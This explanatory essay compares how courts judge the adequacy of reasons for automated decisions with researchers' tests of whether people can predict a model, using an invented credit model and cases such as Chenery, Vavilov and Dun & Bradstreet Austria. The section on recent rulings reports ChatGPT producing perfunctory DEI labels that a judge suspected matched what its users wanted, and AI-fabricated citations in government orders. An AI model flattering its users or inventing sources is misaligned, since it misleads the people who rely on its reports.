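# Judging explanations of AI systems: legal adequacy and tests of whether people can predict the system

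## Two tests of an explanation

Banks, public agencies and employers use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which job applicants reach an interview. Much of this software learned its rules from records of past cases, and its developers often cannot tell from its inner workings why it treated one person as it did. An explanation of an automated decision describes, in terms a person can follow, how the system got from the facts it had to its result.

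Courts and AI researchers use different tests to judge whether an explanation is good enough. Legal adequacy is the standard by which a court or regulator decides whether the reasons for a decision are sufficient. It depends largely on contestability, which is whether the affected person can challenge the decision effectively with what the decision-maker has told them. Researchers often measure predictive understanding instead, which is how well a person can predict what the system will output.

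### Explaining one decision

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation of a decision as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker went from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let the reader tell how much a given input mattered. In practice, the explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes or two different cases had the same one. For example, a bank may properly treat income as decisive, but it loses trust if it gives income heavy weight for one applicant and almost none for a similar one.

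An investigator can answer these questions without examining the system's internals. If they suspect that race affected a loan decision, they can resubmit the application with only the race changed and see whether the result changes. This check is crude, because changing one field leaves in place other data that could reveal the same trait. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues also point out, software can reconstruct a person's age or gender from shopping records.

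Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local knowledge, the reasons for a specific decision such as a bank's rejection of a loan application, from global knowledge, the general patterns in a system's behaviour. They suggest that global knowledge matters most to someone looking for bias or scientific insight, and local knowledge to someone who needs a specific decision justified. The reasons for one decision can differ from the general pattern. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, imagines a credit model that gives income half the weight overall but refuses one applicant because of their credit history. If told only the overall weights, that applicant would misunderstand why they were refused.

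Different people may want an explanation for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for the person affected: understanding why the decision was made, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to get a better result next time. A reviewing court wants to know whether the decision-maker considered what the law requires, such as a child's interests in a custody case, and left out what the law forbids. An overseer, whose job is to watch an AI system and who can correct, override or stop it, has to think about cases that have not come up yet. Górski adds developers, auditors and internal oversight boards, and doubts that any single explanation can serve them all. In research he cites, lawyers were shown texts in which software had marked the passages that most influenced its classification.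 They were unsure what to make of the markings because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

Explanations also take time and effort, so people don't demand one for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally feel entitled to an explanation when the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing it was a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. A casino has no grounds to ask a winning roulette player to explain a bet, but a borrower who was refused a loan usually has a better claim to an explanation.

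### An invented credit model

The model below is far simpler than anything a bank would be likely to run, so a reader can check every claim about it by hand. It approves applicants who qualify by either of two routes. The income route requires an income of at least 30,000 and debt under 40% of income. The job route requires five years in the job and no missed payment. The model refuses everyone else.

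Applicant A has an income of 28,000, debt at 35% of income, two years in the job and no missed payment.

| Route | Condition | Applicant A | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Income at least 30,000 | 28,000 | No |
| Income | Debt under 40% of income | 35% | Yes |
| Job | Five years in the job | Two years | No |
| Job | No missed payment | None missed | Yes |

A fails each route by one condition, so the model refuses the loan. The lender then tells A, correctly, that an income of 30,000 would have changed the result. A's debt of 9,800 would be just under 33% of that income, so A would have met every condition of the income route.

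The lender's sentence is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving such statements for automated decisions. In their opening example, which closely resembles A's case, a lender turned down a borrower with an income of £30,000 a year but would have accepted the same borrower with £45,000. Their general form lists some variables and their actual values, then gives other values that would have produced a different result with everything else held constant. For A, the variable is income, the actual value is 28,000 and the alternative is 30,000.

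Wachter and colleagues say the alternative should ideally differ from the facts as little as possible. This requires a measure of distance, and philosophers have never agreed on one. A's lender offered only one counterfactual, but five years in the job would also have got A the loan. Whether another 2,000 a year is a smaller change than another three years with the same employer depends on A's prospects, and nothing in the model settles it. Wachter and colleagues therefore think it will often be more helpful to offer several counterfactuals, chosen by considering what the person could realistically change.

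### Cause, justification and prediction

"Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for a cause, that is, for whatever produced the output. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology have found out about explanation, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and puts causes at the centre of it. Among the formal accounts he reviews is one by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Put informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if three things hold:

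- the facts and the outcome both really occurred;
- had the facts been otherwise, the outcome would not have occurred;
- the set contains nothing irrelevant.

A's income of 28,000 and two years in the job each meet all three conditions. A's debt does not, because the model would have refused A at any level of debt. The refusal therefore has two separate causes. A could have got the loan by changing either one, but the lender mentioned only one of them.

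Explanations normally leave out some causes. Miller reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of anything and pick out one or two causes according to what they want to know. They also tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. If A wants to know why the loan was refused rather than approved, income is a fair answer. But suppose A has a colleague who also earns 28,000 and got the loan after six years in the job with no missed payment. If A wants to know why the colleague was approved and A was not, the answer has to be something other than income.

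A justification is an account of why the output is acceptable. The model contains four conditions and no argument for any of them. To justify refusing A, the lender would have to add reasons from outside the model, perhaps that borrowers with low incomes and short job histories have defaulted more often, and that the law allows lenders to consider income. Górski thinks a refused customer needs this kind of justification. He observes that people expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument connecting them, not a report of which neurons fired.

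Writers disagree on whether a justification has to include the cause. Miller adopts a definition on which a justification need not try to describe how the decision was actually made. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) says that a justification consists of an explanation of what led to the decision and an argument that the decision is right and just. The choice of definition matters because what causes a decision may not justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the reasons that favour an action, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it, from the reasons that guided the person who acted. An earlier version of the entry describes a character called Galahad, who is doing something pointless that he believes is a good means to an indefensible end. His beliefs and desires explain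 what he is doing, but nothing justifies it.

The opposite case is more worrying for anyone reviewing decisions. A decision-maker can give an excellent justification that played no part in the decision, and may do so sincerely, since people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own choices afterwards, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. The lender's sentence to A is faithful, though incomplete. If the lender had blamed A's debts, the reason would have been respectable but false.

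A prediction is a claim about what the system will do next. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel held that explanations and predictions share a structure, and that the ability to foresee events, and where possible control them, is one of two concerns that drive science. *Covering Law Explanation*, a set of notes on his theory, describes an explanation as "a prediction made after the fact". In a well-known counterexample, someone makes magical hand gestures over table salt and drops it in water, where it dissolves. The generalization "All hexed salt dissolves in water" is true and would have predicted the result every time, but it doesn't explain the result because the hex had nothing to do with it.

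With the credit model, too, if everyone who applied through one branch happened to fail both routes, a clerk who knew only the branch could predict those refusals perfectly without knowing their cause. Still, prediction is a large part of why people want to know causes. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to build a stable picture of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control.

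### The same sentence before a court and in an experiment

Suppose A complains, and a court has to decide whether "an income of 30,000 would have changed the result" was an adequate reason. The court would ask whether A could understand the sentence, whether the shortfall in income was the real reason for the refusal, and whether A could use the sentence to challenge the decision, for instance by proving that the lender had the wrong salary on file or by disputing the threshold. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued for a similar requirement from the technical side. He said people can contest decisions only if explanations make claims that can be shown to be false, and if there is a way to revise the decision when that happens.

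These questions belong to the legal duty to give reasons, which long predates computers. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find four purposes behind it: better and more just decisions, due process (including the chance to contest a decision), respect for the people involved as reasoning agents, and the decision-maker's authority. The duty has never been universal. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, call reason-giving a hallmark of judging but add that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or none at all. The duty does apply to automated decisions, though the legal basis varies by jurisdiction. US credit statutes require lenders to tell people why they were refused a loan, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the technical literature. India's Supreme Court grounded a duty to give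 reasons in natural justice, the basic rules of fair procedure, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets that duty as covering an administrative decision whatever tool assisted it. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

An experimenter would instead give the sentence to a reader, show the reader an application, ask whether the model will approve it, and count the correct answers. In a forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output on another applicant's application. In a counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with its output, here A's application and its refusal, and predicts the output on a changed version, such as A's application with six years in the job. The score does not depend on whether the reader found the sentence clear or the refusal fair.

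These tests measure simulatability, the degree to which a reader can correctly predict a model's outputs when given an explanation. It became a criterion in interpretability research, the study of how to make AI systems understandable to people, in the 2010s. Lipton used the word in a demanding sense, requiring that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This is possible for the credit model but not for a large neural network. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed experiments in which a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. Around the same time, the US military research agency DARPA, which had started a programme on explainable AI in 2016, defined simulatability as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026)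 describes the result as a change of focus from faithfulness to the model's internals to what an explanation lets its reader do.

Lawyers have some interest in prediction too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that if a lender says income was the deciding factor and the applicant's income then rises, the applicant may reasonably expect to get the loan. They formalize this by treating the explanation as a simple rule that takes the same input as the system and makes its own prediction. The explanation is faithful around a given input if the two predictions agree when that input changes slightly. They require this only in related cases, so a hospital's explanation for a frail, elderly patient need not apply to a young person with cancer. For A, a related case might be an income of 29,000 or 31,000 with everything else unchanged. In a forward simulation, people may well have to predict the decision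 for a much less similar applicant, such as one with heavier debts and ten years in the job.

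## When a reviewing court accepts an official's reasons

The law on adequate reasons is most developed for decisions by public officials. When someone challenges such a decision in court, the judge usually checks whether the official acted lawfully and reasonably instead of remaking the decision. To do this, the judge relies heavily on the official's reasons. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have each set out what those reasons must achieve. Their leading judgments concern human decision-makers, but judges now apply the same kind of law when officials appear to have used a chatbot.

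### The leading judgments

When American courts review an agency's decision, they consider only the grounds the agency relied on. The Supreme Court established this in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganizing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other holders. The Commission said that judge-made principles about managers' duties forbade equal terms. The Court held that those principles did not forbid equal terms, and it would not uphold the refusal on other grounds that the Commission's lawyers raised later. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganizations, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

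*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added a standard for the content of the reasons. The federal road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It argued that manufacturers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach, so the rule might do little good. The Court found that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court will still uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably discern the agency's reasoning.

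A court can reject a rational explanation if it isn't the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court thought a reasonable official could have chosen to ask the question, but it found the explanation contrived and sent the matter back. This is the closest American administrative law comes to requiring faithfulness. Such inquiries are rare because courts look into an official's private thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith. An official may also have unstated motives, as long as the stated one is genuine.

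In the United Kingdom, the standard summary of the law on reasons comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004). Linda Porter, a Romani woman, had lived for years without planning permission in a mobile home on protected land. A planning inspector granted her a personal permission to stay, citing her status as a Gypsy, her chronic ill health and the lack of another site in the area. The council complained that the inspector had not explained the decision properly, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the decision. Lord Brown wrote that reasons can be brief but must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader see what the inspector concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". A challenger must also show that the defect in the reasons caused them substantial prejudice.

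Canada's Supreme Court restated its own test in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), holding that a decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible to the person subject to it, and that the reasons must respond to the central points the person raised. Alexander Vavilov's parents were Russian spies living in Toronto under false names when he was born. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship on the ground that the law excludes children of a foreign government's employees. Vavilov had argued that the exclusion covers only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, and the registrar failed to deal with important parts of that argument.

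### The elements of adequate reasons

| Element | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed reader | The reviewing court and the interested public | Parties who already know the issues and arguments | The person subject to the decision |
| Record that counts | Everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly | The decision letter, read with the parties' arguments | The reasons, read with the evidence, submissions, policies and past decisions |
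| When the reasons must exist | When the agency acts | Normally when the official issues the decision | Normally when the official issues the decision |
| Enough detail | The court can discern the agency's path | Conclusions on the main disputed issues | An answer to the central arguments, fuller when the stakes are higher |
| Usual remedy | The agency must decide again | The court quashes the decision if the defect caused substantial prejudice | The official must decide again, unless only one outcome is possible |

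The rules on timing stop officials and their lawyers from inventing better reasons once a case begins, but leave some room for clarification. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), for example, the English Court of Appeal accepted that later evidence may explain the stated reasons but should not normally replace them.

A court that rejects an official's reasons often just sends the case back, and the official can then reach the same result for better reasons, as the Commission did in *Chenery*. The Supreme Court of Canada saw no point in sending Vavilov's case back, so he kept his citizenship.

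None of these elements requires evidence about an actual reader. The judge reads the decision and decides what a suitably informed person would understand from it. Nobody asks the recipient to restate the reasons or answer questions about them. The British prejudice requirement comes closest to examining a real person's position, but challengers meet it by argument. For instance, a developer might say that a refusal letter was too vague to show whether a revised scheme had any chance of approval.

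A court also does not check whether the recipient could predict another decision. Suppose applicant A from the invented credit model had applied to a public loan fund and appealed on the grounds of income and length of employment. A letter dealing properly with both points could satisfy a court without mentioning the requirement that debt stay under 40% of income, because nobody disputed A's debts. Someone who had read only that letter could not predict the decision for an applicant with a good income and debt at 60% of it. The law lets officials leave out whatever the parties did not argue about, but people in a forward simulation test may well need that information to predict the system's decisions.

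### How far reasons predict the next decision

Reasons still give some information about future cases, because a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. An official who refuses a licence because the premises have no fire exit implies that the next applicant without one is likely to be refused too. In *Porter*, Lord Brown treated this as part of the purpose of giving reasons. He said that they should help disappointed developers assess their prospects of getting permission for something else, and help people who opposed a development see how the same approach might affect later applications.

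Courts strengthen the connection by expecting officials to explain changes in policy or practice. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, although it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. *Vavilov* similarly requires Canadian officials to justify departing from a long-standing practice, although past decisions do not bind them as precedents bind courts. A reader who knows how an agency has treated similar cases can therefore expect the same treatment, or at least an explanation if the agency changes its approach.

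Sometimes a judge strikes down a policy partly because the people subject to it can't tell what it permits. In 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told organizations with federal grants to prevent teenage pregnancy that their materials must not, among other things, "normalize" sexual activity among minors. Judge Howell set the policy aside that October. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), recounts her finding that the policy was so vague that it amounted to a "we-know-it-when-we-see-it" standard. Her finding concerns prediction, but she based it on the notice and the arguments and did not measure how well grant holders could guess what HHS would accept.

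Reasons are least useful for predicting decisions when officials weigh several considerations together. The inspector in Porter's case relied on her status, her poor health and the lack of another site. A healthy applicant in otherwise the same position could not tell from the decision whether the other two considerations would be enough. The inspector did not need to decide that, and a court would not normally criticize an inspector for not doing so. Precedent narrows the range of likely outcomes, but much of the remaining uncertainty comes from discretion that the law deliberately gives officials.

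### Holding automated decisions to the same standard

Some European administrative lawyers think the standard for human officials should apply unchanged to automated decisions. They start from the difference between a decision's cause and its justification. In their example, a Danish parent claims compensation for earnings lost while caring for a seriously ill child. If the authority refuses because the illness isn't serious enough, it must identify the statutory requirement, the relevant facts about the illness and why those facts fall short. Like Górski, they see no use for a report on the decision-maker's neurons, and they consider a description of a model's mathematical weights equally irrelevant.

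Supporters also find the existing duties demanding enough. Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful, cover the whole decision and address the specific case. German law requires the essential factual and legal grounds. EU law requires the considerations of fact and law that determined the decision. France and the United Kingdom rely more on particular statutes and procedural safeguards. Officials generally have to say more when a decision affects someone more severely or they have more discretion. Keeping one standard also leaves the agency fully responsible for the decision, however it produced the draft. Data-protection law adds separate rights for people subject to solely automated decisions, but supporters consider the administrative duty more robust because it applies whatever technology the agency used.

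To keep automated drafts up to this standard, they propose an "administrative Turing test". A human and a machine each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which is which, finalizes whichever draft is more convincing and explains the decision better. The final version is then added to the machine's training data. The test would expose drafts that are obviously worse than a caseworker's. It is much less suited to checking whether the reasons are true, as the Danish requirement demands, since a false reason can be more convincing than a true one. The senior official would have to check the facts and the law independently, which would take up some of the time the machine was meant to save.

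A system trained only on past decisions would tend to repeat them, which might make it easier to predict than a caseworker. The proposal's supporters regard this repetition as a danger. If doctors start to diagnose an illness differently, for example, a human official can take account of that when deciding who qualifies. They would therefore have people draft some decisions from scratch and add those to the training data, so that the agency's practice could keep developing.

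The law professor Cary Coglianese and his co-author David Lehr argue that US agencies can use machine learning and still meet their duty to give reasons. Deeks's *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their argument that administrative law doesn't demand anything close to full transparency and that courts already defer to agencies that rely on complex modelling within their expertise. On their view, an agency should generally succeed in court if it can show that the algorithm performed as intended and serves a justified objective. Coglianese and Lehr also expect that agencies will usually be able to explain predictions about individuals, and they accept that better explanation techniques would make heavy use of algorithms easier to defend.

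Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strongest for general rules. If an agency uses a model to forecast how a chemical will affect public health, evidence about the data, the type of model and its error rate bears directly on whether the resulting rule is rational. They also foresee algorithms granting pilots' licences or deciding disability claims, where the same evidence is less useful. If a claimant says that the agency misread a medical report, telling her that the model is right 95% of the time doesn't answer her complaint. In Canada, *Vavilov* would require the agency to respond if the point was central to her claim. The legal scholar Danielle Citron worries more broadly, as Deeks also reports, that if the algorithm is opaque, the court cannot see what rule the agency actually applied and so has little to review.

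Deeks argues that judges should insist on some explanation and develop the requirements case by case. A court reviewing a general rule might want to know how the whole model works and how reliable it is. In a dispute about one person, it might want to know which facts mattered and whether changing them would have altered the result. Judges would also have to decide who the explanation is for, how complex it can be, and how long a user should need to understand it. An experimenter would ask a similar question about time, but Deeks expects judges to answer it through litigation. She suggests that a court might defer less to an agency that bought a black-box system from a private company, since the prediction would no longer rest on the agency's own expertise.

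### Whether a model has reasons to give

A more basic objection to treating automated decisions like human ones is that a statistical model does not act for reasons. *Chenery* and *Department of Commerce* both concern the grounds on which somebody acted. A person acts on considerations that persuade them, but on this objection a model only computes an output, and no consideration persuades it of anything. An agency could find considerations that support the output, but only afterwards, so every explanation of a model's decision would be the kind of after-the-fact justification that *Chenery* rules out.

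The usual answer is that courts review the institution's reasons, and institutions don't have a single mind either. Five commissioners may vote for the same order with five different motives, and a court will still review the commission's published grounds. Officials also adopt other people's work. In *Vavilov*, the Court found the registrar's reasons largely in an analyst's report. An official who reads a machine's draft, checks it against the file and the law, and issues it as their own has adopted reasons in much the same way. Those reasons exist when the agency acts, so *Chenery* doesn't prevent a court from accepting them.

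This answer works only if an official actually considered the draft. If the official signs without reading, or the software sends out refusals by itself, the text may not give reasons anyone acted on. *Department of Commerce* also makes it hard to say that only the published reasons matter. Ross had formally and publicly adopted his explanation, but the Court rejected it because evidence showed that the decision had come about in another way. An agency that selects cases with an algorithm and then has staff write respectable reasons for the results could face the same objection. A separate question is whether officials must also look into a system's reliability before relying on it.

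### Recent rulings

A New York case decided in May 2026 shows how much can depend on the record. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research and public projects, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body created that year to cut federal spending, had controlled the process. For grants that NEH staff had not flagged, one of them pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He required a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

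The answers went into the spreadsheets used to choose grants for cancellation. ChatGPT had classed a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes as DEI, with an explanation that only restated the subject and added "#DEI". NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that a chatbot had written these explanations. He objected that some of them identified no DEI component, but the DOGE employees overruled him and sent cancellation letters under his name. One version said that the projects no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the terms of the grant, but did not explain how the grants had been chosen.

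The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Judge McMahon relied on *State Farm* and *Department of Commerce* to find this inadequate, because she could not tell whether the stated justifications were the real ones without the material that had informed the decision. She ordered the government to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, which helped reveal the chatbot's role. She later blocked the grant cancellations, as ABC News reported in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Her ruling rested on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, so she did not decide whether reasons written by a chatbot can ever be adequate.

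McMahon also remarked that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had picked up what the DOGE employees wanted and supplied explanations to match. She inferred this from the repeated requests and the poor quality of the answers. An experimenter would have tested it by rewording the question, running the same descriptions again and comparing the results.

Courts also examined citations in other 2026 rulings. In August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the teenage pregnancy policy HHS had put into new calls for grant applications was probably arbitrary because HHS had imposed conditions without explaining them. The court suspended the policy while the case continued but declined to restore grants that HHS had already ended. According to a press account quoted in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), the judge found that, of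 seven articles HHS cited, two appeared to be invented and three others did not exist in the journals named. The judge called such references a hallmark of AI-generated citations.

India's Supreme Court has adopted a much stricter rule than *Porter*, which requires someone complaining of defective reasons to show that the defect caused them substantial prejudice. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026), decided on 2 September 2026, a customs official had fined a trader about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. The judges themselves looked up the authorities the official had cited and found that some did not exist and others did not support the point. The Court set the fine aside without considering whether the trader had misdeclared the diamonds, and sent the case to a different officer of the same rank. It applied an earlier ruling that a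 decision relying on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents had no direct bearing on the result.

The Bombay High Court dealt with a similar complaint on 30 October 2026. Quanta Logistics, which was challenging a customs order of 11 August, said that the commissioner had used AI without thinking independently. Joshi (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that the company's lawyer showed that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order appeared in no database. The company had asked the department for copies and received none. The department agreed that the court could quash the order and send the matter back for a new decision. *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026), from the research publication Contestability, cautions that the court recorded no finding,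 and no admission by the department, that the commissioner had used AI, so the case is weak authority on automated reasoning.

The case is more useful as an illustration of contestability. Quanta could challenge the order because Supreme Court judgments are public, and it could discover that two of them were missing without access to the department's software. Contestability compares this with an imagined customs order based on an unexplained risk score. The importer could not look up the score and would have to ask the department about it. That would help only if the department had kept the data behind the score and someone with authority could rerun the calculation.

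## What a person refused by an automated system must be told

Private companies can usually turn a customer away without giving reasons, but legislators have made exceptions for some decisions that rely on software. Courts have interpreted the exception in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, in particular detail. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the GDPR permits such a decision, the person can usually contest it, give their side and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

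Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that the right exists and set out what the explanation has to achieve.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

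A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in October 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not help her understand how it had reached her score.

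CK won but received no new information, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that D&B's account did not match the refusal. The score and other details D&B had sent her suggested very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

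The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value D&B gave CK on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

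An invented example shows why the expert wanted all of this. Suppose a credit bureau gives 20 points for more than five years at the same address, 10 points for one to five years and none for less. The formula might show only that the bureau adds the address points to the points for other factors. A person who has lived somewhere for four years needs the ranges to see why they received 10 points, and their own recorded data to notice if the bureau has put down four months. Other people's scores help show whether the bureau follows the rule it describes. The SAFE Finance Blog, from a research institute in Frankfurt, classes the formula as a global explanation because it describes how the model treats everyone. With the full list, CK could have recalculated her own score and predicted anyone else's.

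### What the Court required

The CJEU started from the purpose of the right instead of adopting the expert's list. Paragraph 55 identifies that purpose as enabling people to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The Court reasoned that people can't do this properly unless they first understand the reasons for the decision, so it recognized a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The company therefore owes as much information as the person needs to contest the decision.

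The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining it. A general leaflet about credit scoring or a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough, so the requirement comes close to one of faithfulness. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch in CK's case, D&B would have to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

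The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Under paragraph 59, a company fails this requirement if it merely sends "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or describes every step in detail. Even a perfectly accurate formula can leave most people unable to tell what counted against them. An experimenter testing whether people can predict the system might judge the formula more favorably, since a patient reader with a calculator could use it to predict every output.

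Paragraph 62 suggests a simpler approach. For profiling like D&B's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the lender telling applicant A that an income of 30,000 would have changed the decision. A can understand and dispute that explanation without knowing anything about the model, and the company reveals very little of its formula.

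The Court said only that a national court "could" accept such a statement, and a judge would have good reason to look closely at one, because the company chooses which variation to mention. Suppose A's lender also gave men extra points, and A would have got the loan either as a man or with a higher income. The sentence about income would be true, but it would hide A's best argument. The Court did not consider whether such a statement helps people predict other decisions.

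The judgment also leaves CK with limited means of checking what D&B tells her. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can determine that the decision was actually based on it. The Court did not include this condition in its answer. In paragraph 63, the Court says that people can check whether their personal data are correct, but under a different part of Article 15. CK therefore has a right to a true account of the procedure, but not necessarily to the materials she would need to verify it.

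A regulator or court may be able to test the company's explanation for her. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see. The Court held that this must happen case by case, which ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The procedure gives an outsider a chance to compare the explanation with the underlying calculation, though few judges could do that without an expert.

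### How national courts have applied the judgment

National courts have spent much of their time on the earlier question of whether there was an automated decision at all. Credit bureaus say that they only supply scores and that lenders make the decisions. In December 2023, the CJEU rejected this as a general defence in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), holding that SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender's choice heavily depends. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts then divided. Several first-instance courts were willing to infer that lenders relied on the score, while the higher regional courts demanded specific proof for each refusal.

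The regional court in Bayreuth took the more generous view in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025). A woman had applied to many banks for small consumer loans and received only refusals, some of which mentioned her SCHUFA score. The court presumed that companies which pay for a score rely on it heavily, and SCHUFA offered no evidence against this. The court ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. It cited paragraph 62 and said this would help people avoid behaviour that harms their score. It also awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness, though it accepted that the banks might have refused her the loans even if SCHUFA had followed the law.

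Leaving out an item is one kind of variation, and it gives people different information from the lender's sentence to A. The invented credit model would have approved A if either the income condition or the condition on years in the job had been left out, but leaving out the debt condition would have changed nothing. A would learn both causes of the refusal, but not that the income threshold is 30,000.

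The Bayreuth court also anticipated a flaw in this method. Suppose a bureau deducts 50 points from anyone with at least one unpaid bill, and an applicant has two. Removing just one bill leaves the score unchanged, so an item-by-item list would suggest that neither mattered. The court therefore told SCHUFA to group similar items in such cases and state what the score would be without the whole group.

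On 19 November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the original SCHUFA case to the CJEU, asked for somewhat more. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the claimant applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. The court held that SCHUFA must name the data it used, rank them by influence, explain how changes in them would alter the score, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk. SCHUFA could keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the regional data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA but let the commissioner choose the measures, and it allowed an appeal. By then the claimant had waited more than seven years, so an explanation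 could hardly have helped her get that loan.

SCHUFA replaced its score on 17 March 2026, according to PwC Legal. PPC Land reports that the new score uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and that each criterion has published points that consumers can add up themselves. The new score suggests that the trouble with a formula is its complexity. A table of twelve criteria and their points is also a formula, but many people could use it to work out exactly how a change in their circumstances would affect their score.

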